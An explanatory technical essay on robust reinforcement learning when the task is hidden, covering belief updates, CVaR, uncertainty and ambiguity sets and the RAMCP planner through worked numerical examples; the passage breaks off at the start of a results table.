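# Robust reinforcement learning when the current task is uncertain

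## What it means not to know the current task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program that plans treatments, learns from rewards which actions to take. Much of its theory assumes a single environment in which the agent can practise without limit. The goal of robust reinforcement learning is behaviour that still works when the environment differs from the one the agent trained in or expected. Often the environments differ only in a few hidden quantities, such as the weight of a load or the growth rate of a tumour, and the agent has to act before it knows them.

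*Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a simulated robot arm holds a peg and has to push it into one of two boxes. The nearer box has a small hole that only thinner pegs fit. The farther box accepts every peg but takes longer to reach, and the arm earns one point for each time step that the peg spends in a box. An episode lasts 50 steps, which is only enough to try one box. At the start, the arm knows neither the size of its peg nor its own gain, which is how far it moves in response to a given command. The arm can work out its gain within one or a few steps by moving and comparing the movement with the command. But it can measure the peg's size only by pushing the peg against a hole, and by then it has already chosen its box.

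### Tasks, policies and values

The standard model of a sequential decision is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to fix the odds of what comes next. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one run,

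$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

and since the run is partly a matter of chance, so is $G$. In a short episode like the arm's, the sum stops at the last step and $\gamma$ can be 1.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, described in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a policy maps everything the agent has seen so far to a probability for each action. When the MDP is known, this generality is unnecessary because a single policy that looks only at the current state and never randomises achieves the highest expected return from every state. When the task is hidden, the history matters again because it holds the only evidence about which task this is.

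A contextual MDP makes the hidden part explicit. It is a family of MDPs with the same states and actions, one for each value of a context $c$, and the context determines the transition probabilities $P^c$ and the rewards $r^c$. For the arm, $c$ is the pair (peg size, gain). The context stays fixed for the episode unless stated otherwise, and "task" is another word for it. The task value of a policy is its expected return in one given context,

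$$J(\pi; c) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, c}[G].$$

The same structure fits problems far from robotics. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a cancer patient as the context. The tumour's make-up and growth parameters are hidden, and the clinician has to infer them from blood tests and past treatments.

Not knowing the context is epistemic uncertainty, which more evidence can in principle remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains once the context is known. One of the simulated robots that Xie, Sodhani and colleagues tested has a faulty joint that ignores each command with some fixed probability. The robot could learn that probability, but it could not predict with certainty whether the next command would get through.

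### From observations to a belief

A belief $b$ is a probability distribution over contexts. After each observation $o$ the agent can revise it by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(c) = \frac{b(c)\, P(o \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} b(c')\, P(o \mid c')} .$$

Here $P(o \mid c)$, the likelihood, is the probability of that observation in context $c$, given the state and the action just taken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arm is either strong or weak and that the agent starts at 0.5 for each. A strong arm answers a certain command with a long movement 90% of the time, a weak one 20% of the time. The agent sends the command and sees a long movement. Its belief that the arm is strong becomes

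$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82,$$

and a second long movement takes it to about 0.95.

These movements contain no information about the peg. A long movement is as likely with a thick peg as with a thin one, so the two likelihoods cancel. An agent that started 70% sure that the peg is thin is still 70% sure after forty movements.

A point estimate $\hat{c}$ reduces the belief to one best guess, such as the most probable context. A Bayes-adaptive MDP instead plans with the whole belief by making it (or the history behind it) part of the state, so an action can be worth taking for what it will reveal. For the arm, this helps with the gain but hardly at all with the size, because information about the size arrives too late to use.

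### How the estimate goes wrong

The most ordinary cause of error is too little interaction. A weak arm makes two long movements in a row one time in 25, and when that happens the agent becomes 95% sure of the wrong context. The agent's calculation is correct, and a longer run would normally correct the mistake. Sparse data can also cause errors before deployment. In the tumour model that Xie, Wang and colleagues use, the two parameters for growth and for competition between cell types are based on the records of only 32 patients. The model uses the same two values for all 32, although it fits three patients rather poorly.

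More data does not help when two contexts produce identical data. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues call a context $c$ non-identifiable from the data that policy $\pi$ collects if other contexts $c'$ exist with

$$P^{c,\pi}(h) = P^{c',\pi}(h),$$

where $h$ is the history so far. The policy in this definition is important. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, a paper on learning to explore from recorded data, makes the point at the level of single decisions: *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) works with "identifying" state-action pairs, those at which two tasks differ in their transitions or rewards. If the agent never visits such a pair, its data cannot separate the tasks. For peg size, the identifying pair is a push against the small hole, and trying it uses up the episode.

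Failing to identify the context matters only if acting on the wrong one lowers the return. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues measure this loss as the gap between the return of the best policy for the true context and the return of a policy meant for a context that the agent cannot tell apart from it. Suppose the near box takes 20 steps to reach, leaving 30 points if the peg fits and none if it does not, while the far box always yields 20. An agent that treats a thin peg as thick then loses 10 points, and one that treats a thick peg as thin loses all 20. Xie and colleagues also suggest the entropy of the belief (how spread out it is) as a rough indicator of identifiability. Low entropy does not guarantee that the agent has identified the context, because an agent that starts out 99% sure of a thin peg and learns nothing has a very concentrated belief without any evidence for it.

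The third cause is a wrong prior or a wrong likelihood model. In the example of the two long movements, if only one arm in ten is strong, the correct probability that this arm is strong is 0.69 rather than 0.95. It is also 0.69 if the prior was right but weak arms make long movements 60% of the time. The two errors have the same effect after two observations, but their effects differ as data accumulate. More data will eventually correct a mistaken prior, provided that the prior gave the true context some probability and the data can identify it. With a mistaken likelihood, more data can make the belief worse. If a weak arm makes about 60 long movements in 100, an agent that still uses the old likelihoods will conclude from those 100 movements, at odds of more than 1,000 to 1, that the arm is strong.

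For the peg, the data don't correct even a bad prior. If data carry no information about a parameter, the agent still holds its initial belief about it when it chooses. Robustness has the most to offer when the parameter is decisive and nothing corrects the agent's belief about it.

### Trusting the estimate, or fearing everything

System identification means inferring the context from the states, actions and rewards observed so far. In the conventional form that *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (2021) describes, the agent knows which properties vary and not their values, infers the values, and conditions its policy on them as if they were true. (The same paper notes an awkward circularity: training of this kind needs a good identifier and a good initial policy to begin with.)

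Acting on the single best guess can be a mistake even when the belief is perfect. If the agent believes a thin peg is 60% likely, its best guess is "thin", and the policy for thin pegs goes to the near box. That earns $0.6 \times 30 = 18$ points on average, while the far box always earns 20. Planning with the full belief avoids this error, but the choice still depends on the exact probability, because the near box is better on average once the probability of a thin peg passes two thirds. An agent that believes the probability is 0.7 will therefore go near. If the true frequency is 0.5, it loses 5 points an episode on average compared with the far box, and earns nothing half the time. Policies are also fragile to errors in the model of the environment as a whole. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a policy learned in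 an idealised environment might fail catastrophically after small changes to it.

The obvious remedy is to prepare for every context that could occur, but the resulting policy can be too cautious. An arm that guards against all peg sizes always goes to the far box and loses 10 points on every thin peg, even if thick pegs are rare. If some pegs fitted neither box, every policy would have a worst case of zero, and a purely worst-case objective would score a good policy the same as a useless one. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues found problems with both relying on an estimate and preparing for the worst in a simpler task, in which an agent steers round an obstacle of unknown size. The agent that relied on its inferred size tended to pass too close and touch the obstacle. The agent trained against the worst sizes in a given range kept to the edge of the largest possible obstacle even when the real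 one was small.

### Four definitions for the ground in between

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, replaces the single worst outcome with an average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For a random outcome $Z$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_0^{\alpha} q_u(Z)\, du ,$$

where $q_u(Z)$ is the $u$-quantile, the level below which the worst fraction $u$ of outcomes lies. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the worst case. With a 0.7 probability of a thin peg, the worst half of outcomes at the near box consists of 0.3 with no points and 0.2 with 30, so CVaR at level 0.5 is 12, well short of the far box's 20. (CVaR is also the mean under a worst-case belief, an equivalence that a small worked decision makes easy to see.) It makes a difference what one puts in for $Z$. If $Z$ is the task value $J(\pi;c)$, luck within a task averages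 out first and CVaR looks at the worst tasks. If $Z$ is the return $G$, an unlucky run in an easy task counts as a bad outcome too.

An uncertainty set is a set of contexts, or of models, that the policy must handle. Often it is a ball of some radius $\rho$ round a point estimate:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\, c : \lVert c - \hat{c} \rVert \le \rho \,\}, \qquad \text{with the objective} \quad \max_\pi \min_{c \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi; c).$$

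The set does not assign probabilities to the contexts inside it, so the policy must account for a context at the edge as fully as for the estimate itself. This makes the choice of radius important. A radius that is too large makes the policy overly cautious everywhere, but the true context may lie outside the set if the radius is too small.

An ambiguity set is a set of probability distributions, usually of beliefs round the inferred one, the nominal belief $\hat{b}$. Distance between beliefs needs a measure, and a common one is total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For a finite number of contexts it equals half the sum of absolute differences:

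$$\mathcal{B} = \Big\{\, b : \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_c |b(c) - \hat{b}(c)| \le \varepsilon \,\Big\}, \qquad \text{with the objective} \quad \max_\pi \min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_c b(c)\, J(\pi; c).$$

The agent uses its belief without adjustment when $\varepsilon = 0$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the set contains every possible belief. The worst of these puts all its weight on the worst context, so the objective is the worst case over all contexts.

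Papers use "uncertainty set" and "ambiguity set" interchangeably. Grand-Clément writes "uncertainty set" for a set of transition probabilities, while *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) and the cancer paper by Xie, Wang and colleagues write "ambiguity set" for the same kind of object. The terms are easy to confuse because a transition model is itself a collection of probability distributions (over next states). But being unsure which model is true is a different problem from being unsure how probable each model is, so the two should have different names. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does separate them. It starts with an ambiguity set of distributions over action values, and the expected values under those distributions form what it calls the implied uncertainty set.

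Rectangularity, finally, is an assumption about the imaginary adversary that picks the worst case. In its most common form the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, so that the uncertainty set is a product of local sets:

$$\mathcal{U} = \bigotimes_{(s,a)} \mathcal{U}_{s,a} .$$

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, the worst case for the whole future splits into one small minimisation per state and action. Ordinary dynamic programming, which computes earlier values from later ones, then works almost unchanged. A weaker version of this assumption lets the adversary choose separately only for each state. Without some such structure, these problems become very unwieldy, according to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*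 (2025).

Rectangularity, though convenient, suits a hidden context poorly. A real arm has the same gain everywhere, but a rectangular adversary may make it weak in one position and strong in the next, so the policy prepares for combinations that cannot occur. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a review of robust MDPs, report that rectangular assumptions are known for this conservatism. A second drawback matters more for an agent that could learn. When the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, some optimal robust policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. An agent that follows this policy cannot make use of having just measured its own gain. Algorithms that include the agent's belief in the state let it use such measurements, but they must then specify how far the adversary may alter the belief at each step,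 which brings back rectangularity in another form.

Calling an algorithm "robust" doesn't specify what it guarantees, for which tasks, or under what assumptions. It may guarantee a high average return over unfavorable tasks, a minimum return on every task in a set, or a good expected return under every belief close to the inferred one. Any of these guarantees may fail if the true context lies outside the set, the likelihood model is wrong, or training only approximates the optimum described in the theory.

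## One small decision solved under each objective

Suppose that there are three possible contexts, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and that the agent gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It has to commit to one of three policies before it observes anything, so learning plays no part. The task values, which are invented, are these:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
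| Policy A | 10 | 8 | −10 | 7.4 |
| Policy B | 7 | 7 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Policy C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A does best in the two likely contexts and very badly in the unlikely one. B earns somewhat less than A in the likely contexts but avoids a very bad result in the unlikely one. C earns the same in all three contexts. An agent that trusts its belief and maximises the mean chooses A.

Choosing randomly between policies gives no advantage here under any of the objectives below. None of the three policies does better in a higher-numbered context than in a lower-numbered one, so they all have the same worst case, and a mixture's score is the average of the scores of the policies in it.

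### The worst fraction of contexts

To compute CVaR at level $\alpha$, line up the contexts from worst to best and average over the first $\alpha$ of probability. For A at $\alpha = 0.5$ this takes in all of context 3, all of context 2 and 0.1 of context 1:

$$\frac{0.1 \times (-10) + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 10}{0.5} = 4.8 .$$

The same calculation gives 6 for B, and C scores 4 at every level. For general $\alpha$,

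$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(A) = \begin{cases} -10 & \alpha \le 0.1 \\ 8 - 1.8/\alpha & 0.1 \le \alpha \le 0.4 \\ 10 - 2.6/\alpha & \alpha \ge 0.4 \end{cases} \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(B) = \begin{cases} 2 & \alpha \le 0.1 \\ 7 - 0.5/\alpha & \alpha \ge 0.1 . \end{cases}$$

B and C tie at $\alpha = 1/6$, where $7 - 0.5/\alpha = 4$. A and B tie at $\alpha = 0.7$, where $10 - 2.6/\alpha = 7 - 0.5/\alpha$. So C is best below 1/6, B between 1/6 and 0.7, and A above 0.7.

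These thresholds depend on splitting a context's probability, which a common shortcut does not do. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) defines CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the $\alpha$-quantile. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the same expression but restricts it to continuous distributions, where it matches the integral. It does not match with the three contexts here. For any $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4, the shortcut counts the whole of context 2 in A's tail and returns $(-1 + 2.4)/0.4 = 3.5$, although the true CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is −1. The shortcut also changes the choice of policy, since an agent using it would switch from C to B at 0.1 and from B to A at 0.4. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (expected shortfall is another name for CVaR)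 warns that such tail measures can be very sensitive to small changes in the level when the distribution has jumps. Here, A's tail average jumps from −10 to 3.5 as $\alpha$ passes 0.1, while its CVaR rises continuously from −10.

The quantile itself is an even worse guide. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the quantile is 8 for A, 7 for B and 4 for C, so A looks best. The −10 does not affect this quantile because its probability is only 0.1. Maximising the quantile selects C for $\alpha$ up to 0.1 and A for every higher level, so it never selects B.

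### CVaR as a worst case over beliefs

Carrying out the division by 0.5 in the calculation for A gives

$$0.2 \times (-10) + 0.6 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 10 = 4.8 .$$

The three weights add up to one, so they are themselves a belief, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) in the order of the contexts. It doubles the probability of contexts 3 and 2 and takes the difference from context 1. The general statement is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(J(\pi;c)\big) = \min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}_\alpha} \sum_c q(c)\, J(\pi;c), \qquad \mathcal{Q}_\alpha = \Big\{ q : 0 \le q(c) \le \frac{b(c)}{\alpha},\ \sum_c q(c) = 1 \Big\}.$$

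In its dual form, CVaR is the worst expectation over all beliefs that multiply no context's probability by more than $1/\alpha$. The set of these beliefs, $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$, is called the risk envelope. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) states this form for a finite number of scenarios.

If a belief in $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ leaves a bad context below its cap $b(c)/\alpha$ while giving some weight to a better context, moving a little weight from the better context to the worse one keeps the belief in the set and lowers the expectation. The minimizing belief therefore fills contexts to their caps in order, starting with the worst, and leaves at most one context partly full. This belief is the worst $\alpha$ of the original probability, scaled up by $1/\alpha$, so its expectation is the CVaR.

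The inverse of $\alpha$ is therefore the largest factor by which the agent allows its belief to understate the probability of any context. An agent that optimises CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ guards against any context being up to twice as likely as it believes. Papers that measure CVaR on losses often use the opposite convention. For instance, *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses a cap of $1/(1-\beta)$ in its envelope over a posterior belief about an MDP's parameters, so its $\beta = 0.9$ is $\alpha = 0.1$ here.

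CVaR is one of the coherent risk measures, which satisfy a standard list of axioms for assessing risk sensibly. *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) builds on the representation theorem that a risk measure is coherent exactly when it is the worst expectation over some compact, convex set of reweightings of the original probabilities. For the mean, this set contains only the belief itself. The paper's planner, RAMCP, and the planner by Rigter and colleagues both use a dual form to turn risk-averse planning into a game against an adversary.

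So CVaR already uses an ambiguity set. Choosing between CVaR and another ambiguity set means choosing the set's shape and the belief at its centre.

### A ball of beliefs

A total-variation ball limits how much probability can move, in total, from some contexts to others. Within a radius $\varepsilon$, the most damaging belief takes $\varepsilon$ from the best context and gives it to the worst. For A, each unit of probability that moves from context 1 to context 3 costs 20 points. For B it costs 5. The worst-case expectations are

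$$A:\ 7.4 - 20\varepsilon \ \ (\varepsilon \le 0.6), \qquad B:\ 6.5 - 5\varepsilon \ \ (\varepsilon \le 0.9), \qquad C:\ 4 .$$

A is best below $\varepsilon = 0.06$, B is best between 0.06 and 0.5, and C is best above 0.5. At a radius of 0.5, the worst belief for A is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), under which A averages −2.6.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of decision-making against the worst distribution in a set, gives a closed form for the ball. Turned round from losses to task values, it is

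$$\min_{q:\, \mathrm{TV}(q,b) \le \varepsilon} \sum_c q(c) J(\pi;c) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}\big(J(\pi;c)\big) + \varepsilon \min_c J(\pi;c) .$$

For B at a radius of 0.5 this is $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$, which is its tie with C. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, explain the two terms by comparing the ball with two smaller sets. CVaR at level $1-\varepsilon$ corresponds to deleting up to $\varepsilon$ of good probability and rescaling what remains. Huber contamination, an old model from robust statistics, keeps $1-\varepsilon$ of the belief and replaces the rest with an arbitrary distribution, so its worst case is $1-\varepsilon$ times the mean plus $\varepsilon$ times the worst value. The total-variation ball allows deleting and adding at once and contains both of the other sets. Setting $\alpha = 1 - \varepsilon$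 puts all three on one scale:

| Ambiguity set | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level $1-\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon < 0.30$ | 0.30 to 0.83 | $\varepsilon > 0.83$ |
| Huber contamination | $\varepsilon < 0.07$ | 0.07 to 0.56 | $\varepsilon > 0.56$ |
| Total-variation ball | $\varepsilon < 0.06$ | 0.06 to 0.50 | $\varepsilon > 0.50$ |

CVaR and the ball treat rare contexts differently. The choice between B and C depends only on $q(3)$, the probability of context 3, because B averages $7 - 5q(3)$, and the two policies tie when $q(3) = 0.6$. CVaR raises the believed probability from 0.1 to 0.6 by multiplying it by six, while the ball adds 0.5. If the believed probability were only 0.01, CVaR would have to multiply it by 60, so C would be best only below $\alpha = 1/60$. The ball's radius would only have to increase from 0.5 to 0.59.

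The same difference appears in the choice between A and B when the set is small. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) studies how fast the worst-case expectation falls as the set grows. For the ball, the rate is the best task value minus the worst, which is 20 for A and 5 for B. For CVaR, let $\delta = 1/\alpha - 1$ be the proportion by which a context's probability may rise. The rate per unit of $\delta$ is then the best task value minus the mean, which is 2.6 for A and 0.5 for B. A starts 0.9 ahead on the mean and loses this lead at $\varepsilon = 0.9/15 = 0.06$ for the ball and at $\delta = 0.9/2.1 = 3/7$ for CVaR, which is $\alpha = 0.7$. If context 3 had a probability of one in a million, A's rate for the ball would still be 20, but its rate for CVaR would be almost zero if contexts 1 and 2 were also equally good.

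The right cap depends on how the agent's probabilities might be wrong. A cap on the factor by which each probability can change suits an agent whose probabilities are roughly right in proportion, so that "one in a thousand" might really be one in five hundred. A cap on the total probability moved suits an agent that may have missed something altogether, but it makes the agent cautious about contexts for which it has almost no evidence.

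### A set of contexts round the estimate

An uncertainty set specifies which contexts to consider, but not how probable each one is. Here the point estimate is context 1, the most probable one, and the set contains every context whose number is within $\rho$ of 1.

| Radius $\rho$ | Contexts in the set | Worst of A | Worst of B | Worst of C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 4 | A |
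| 1 | 1, 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | −10 | 2 | 4 | C |

B is never the best choice. It is a compromise worth choosing when context 3 has moderate weight, but here context 3 either has no weight or determines the choice.

Unlike CVaR and the total-variation ball, this objective also depends on the distance between contexts. If context 3 were the near neighbour of context 1 and context 2 the distant one, a radius of 1 would be enough to lead to C. Rearranging the contexts this way would not affect CVaR or the ball, which depend only on each context's probability and task value. When the context is a physical quantity such as a weight, a large estimation error is usually less plausible than a small one, and a set based on distance can account for that.

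One can write the uncertainty set as an ambiguity set too: the worst value in $\mathcal{U}$ equals the worst expectation over all beliefs confined to $\mathcal{U}$, because some belief puts everything on the worst context. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* contains a result that makes the comparison sharper. It concerns the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are by the longest move needed to turn one into the other. The worst expectation over a ball of radius $\rho$ in this distance is

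$$\sum_c b(c) \min_{c' :\, |c'-c| \le \rho} J(\pi; c') ,$$

the average, under the nominal belief, of the worst value near each context. If the nominal belief is certain of context 1, this is exactly the uncertainty-set objective. With the full belief (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at the centre and $\rho = 1$, A scores $0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 0.8$, B scores $0.6 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 2 = 5$, and C scores 4. Now B is best. What excluded B was the decision to centre the set on a single guess, which threw away the 0.4 of belief in the other contexts.

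### Deriving the guarantees

Each objective gives a number for the policy it selects, such as 4.5 for B under CVaR at level 0.2. The agent can rely on that number under different conditions for each objective, but all the guarantees assume that the task values are exact.

**If the belief $b$ gives the true probabilities of the contexts, the task value is at least the CVaR with probability at least $1-\alpha$.** The CVaR is the average task value over the worst $\alpha$ of probability. If the contexts in which the policy falls short of its CVaR had a total probability of $\alpha$ or more, they would make up all of that worst $\alpha$, and the average would be below the CVaR. Their total probability must therefore be below $\alpha$. At level 0.2, for example, B has a CVaR of 4.5 and falls short of it only in context 3, which has probability 0.1.

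The bound is often loose, as it is here. A quantile gives a higher number with the same probability but, as the example showed, does not reflect how bad the outcomes below it are. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, describes CVaR as the tightest coherent replacement for the quantile. In terms of losses, CVaR is the smallest coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of outcomes and never falls below the quantile.

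The guarantee weakens gradually if the belief is wrong. If the belief is off by $\delta$ in total variation, the probability it assigns to any event is off by at most $\delta$, so the task value still reaches the CVaR with probability at least $1 - \alpha - \delta$.

**CVaR is a lower bound on the task value in every context with belief at least $\alpha$.** If $b(c) \ge \alpha$, the cap $b(c)/\alpha$ is at least one, so $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ contains the belief that puts all its probability on $c$. The minimum over the set cannot exceed the expectation under that belief, which is $J(\pi;c)$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, this guarantee covers contexts 1 and 2 but not context 3, where B earns 2, less than its CVaR of 4.5. To cover context 3 as well, $\alpha$ must be lowered to 0.1, where C is best.

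This guarantee requires only that the agent gave the true context a probability of at least $\alpha$, which is a weaker condition than nature drawing contexts with the believed probabilities. This reading of the guarantee may be more relevant for an agent that faces one task. Sharma and colleagues remark that the true distribution puts all its mass on one model, so any belief short of certainty is in effect wrong.

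**A total-variation ball gives a lower bound on the average over any population of tasks within its radius.** If contexts actually occur with frequencies $q$ and $\mathrm{TV}(q,b) \le \varepsilon$, the policy's average task value is at least the worst-case expectation. (CVaR offers the same kind of guarantee for every $q$ in its envelope.) For one particular context the ball promises less than its size suggests. The distance between the belief and certainty in context $c$ is

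$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathbb{1}_c, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( 1 - b(c) + \sum_{c' \ne c} b(c') \Big) = 1 - b(c) ,$$

where $\mathbb{1}_c$ is the belief that puts everything on $c$. The ball therefore contains certainty in a context only if its belief is at least $1-\varepsilon$. Context 1 requires a radius of 0.4, context 2 a radius of 0.7 and context 3 a radius of 0.9.

B scores 4.5 under both CVaR at level 0.2 and a ball of radius 0.4, because both allow the probability of context 3 to rise to exactly 0.5. CVaR at 0.2 guarantees at least 4.5 in contexts 1 and 2 individually, because of their probabilities alone, while the ball guarantees it only in context 1. B earns 7 in context 2 because of its task values, but another policy with the same score might do worse there. The ball adds cover for populations in which a context that the agent thought very rare turns out to be fairly common.

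**A worst-case bound over an uncertainty set holds whenever the true context lies in the set.** This follows from the definition of a minimum, and the bound applies to the current task rather than to an average over tasks. With $\rho = 1$, A is certain to earn at least 8 in contexts 1 and 2. The bound does not cover contexts outside the set, and in context 3 the same policy earns −10. If the belief is right, the set contains the true context with probability 0.9, so A earns at least 8 with probability 0.9, a statement of the same form as for CVaR. Statistical methods can use a given amount of data to choose a radius for which such a statement holds.

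### When the belief leaves a context out

If the belief changes to (0.7, 0.3, 0), the agent rules out context 3, and the means become 9.4 for A, 7 for B and 4 for C.

Under CVaR, every belief in the envelope gives context 3 zero weight, whatever the value of $\alpha$, because the envelope only rescales probabilities and the agent's belief gives context 3 a probability of zero. A's CVaR is 8 for $\alpha \le 0.3$ and $10 - 0.6/\alpha$ above that, while B's is always 7. A is best at every level of $\alpha$, however small. As $\alpha$ shrinks, CVaR approaches the worst case among only the contexts to which the agent assigns positive probability, so even the most cautious CVaR agent chooses A and earns −10 if the true context is 3.

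The fault is not peculiar to CVaR. In the representation theorem that Sharma and colleagues use, every coherent risk measure works by multiplying the original probabilities, so none of them can give weight to an outcome that started with none. A ball in Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of how far one distribution is from another, fails in the same way. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q, b) = \sum_c q(c) \log \frac{q(c)}{b(c)} ,$$

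and it is infinite as soon as $q$ gives positive probability to a context where $b$ gives none. A finite radius therefore admits only beliefs that are absolutely continuous with respect to $b$, meaning that they are zero wherever $b$ is zero. No radius is large enough to bring context 3 in. Swapping the two arguments removes this obstacle: $\mathrm{KL}(b,q)$ is only about 0.105 for $q = (0.63, 0.27, 0.1)$.

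The total-variation ball does protect against context 3, because it can move probability to a context that had none. The worst-case expectations are $9.4 - 20\varepsilon$ for A, $7 - 5\varepsilon$ for B and 4 for C, so the best policy changes from A to B at $\varepsilon = 2.4/15 = 0.16$ and from B to C at $\varepsilon = 0.6$. However, not every ball called "total variation" gives this protection. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that most of the literature uses a restricted ball, which also requires absolute continuity. In the restricted ball, the worst shift for A is from context 1 to context 2, which lowers its expectation to no less than 8, so A remains best at every radius.

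If a context has zero probability, more data cannot raise it, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the zero by a likelihood. Giving each context a small minimum probability restores protection in principle, but under CVaR it affects the choice only when the level $\alpha$ is comparably small. With a belief of (0.7, 0.299, 0.001), A remains best for every $\alpha$ above 0.013, and C becomes best only when $\alpha$ is below 1/600.

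The unrestricted ball has the opposite weakness, since its result depends on the worst context on the list. If we add a fourth context, also with zero probability, in which A earns −100, B earns 2 and C earns 4, A's worst-case expectation becomes $9.4 - 110\varepsilon$. B then overtakes A at a radius of about 0.023 instead of 0.16, although the agent's belief has not changed. If contexts and losses are unbounded, the worst case can be infinite at any positive radius, and the objective then no longer distinguishes between policies. Chen, Berrett and colleagues address this problem for contamination sets. They use data to learn a bounded region that contains most of the probability, allow arbitrary contamination only inside it, and separately bound the contribution from outside it.

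## RAMCP, a planner that guards against a wrong prior

The agent in the three-policy example had to commit before it observed anything. An agent that can observe and react has to choose among plans that specify an action for every possible history, and some of those plans give up reward early to gain information that pays off later. Robust Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RAMCP), the planner by Sharma and colleagues, optimises a coherent risk measure over plans of this kind. Its inputs are a finite list of models (another word for contexts), a prior belief $b$ over them and a horizon of $H$ steps. The objective is

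$$\max_\pi\ \rho\big(J(\pi;c)\big), \qquad c \sim b ,$$

where $\rho$ is the risk measure, which is CVaR in all the experiments. Since $\rho$ applies to task values, only the uncertainty about the model counts as risk.

Most risk-sensitive reinforcement learning applies $\rho$ to the total reward instead. Sharma and colleagues argue that a risk measure protects against errors in a distribution, and that the distribution to distrust here is the belief, because it may start as an expert's guess and is then updated with noisy data. They assume the probabilities inside each model are well characterised. Their objective therefore gives no protection if every model on the list has the wrong odds for some side effect of a drug.

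### A game played once per episode

By the dual form of CVaR, the objective equals the expected task value under the worst permitted reweighting of the prior. Sharma and colleagues read this as a zero-sum game with three steps:

1. An adversary chooses a belief from the risk envelope.
2. Chance draws a model from that belief.
3. The agent, which does not see the model, follows its history-dependent policy to the end of the episode.

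The adversary moves only once. The model stays fixed after it is drawn, so the agent's observations are evidence about the rest of the episode.

The first test problem is a bandit small enough to solve by hand. In a bandit, each action (a "pull") yields a random reward and changes nothing else. This one has two models, with prior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and an episode has two pulls.

| | Reward in model 1 | Reward in model 2 |
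|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Action 3 | 1 with probability 0.8, otherwise −1 | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise −1 |
| Action 4 | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise −1 | 1 with probability 0.8, otherwise −1 |

Actions 1 and 2 reveal the model with certainty. After that, the better of actions 3 and 4 earns 0.6 on average. Starting with action 2 therefore gives task values of 1.1 in model 1 and 0.1 in model 2, while starting with action 1 gives 0.5 and 0.6. Under the prior, the average is 0.70 for starting with action 2 and 0.54 for starting with action 1, so a risk-neutral agent starts with action 2.

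CVaR lets the adversary multiply each prior probability by up to $1/\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 0.4 or less, the caps on the two models' probabilities, $0.6/\alpha$ and $0.4/\alpha$, are both at least 1, so the adversary can choose any belief, including certainty in either model. The objective is then the worst case, and lowering $\alpha$ further has no effect. The same happens in any problem once $\alpha$ reaches the smallest prior probability.

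Sharma and colleagues ran the bandit at four levels of $\alpha$. Since they publish the reward probabilities, one can work out the exact optimum at each:

| $\alpha$ | Beliefs in model 1 open to the adversary | Best first pull | Task values (model 1, model 2) | Mean under the prior | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
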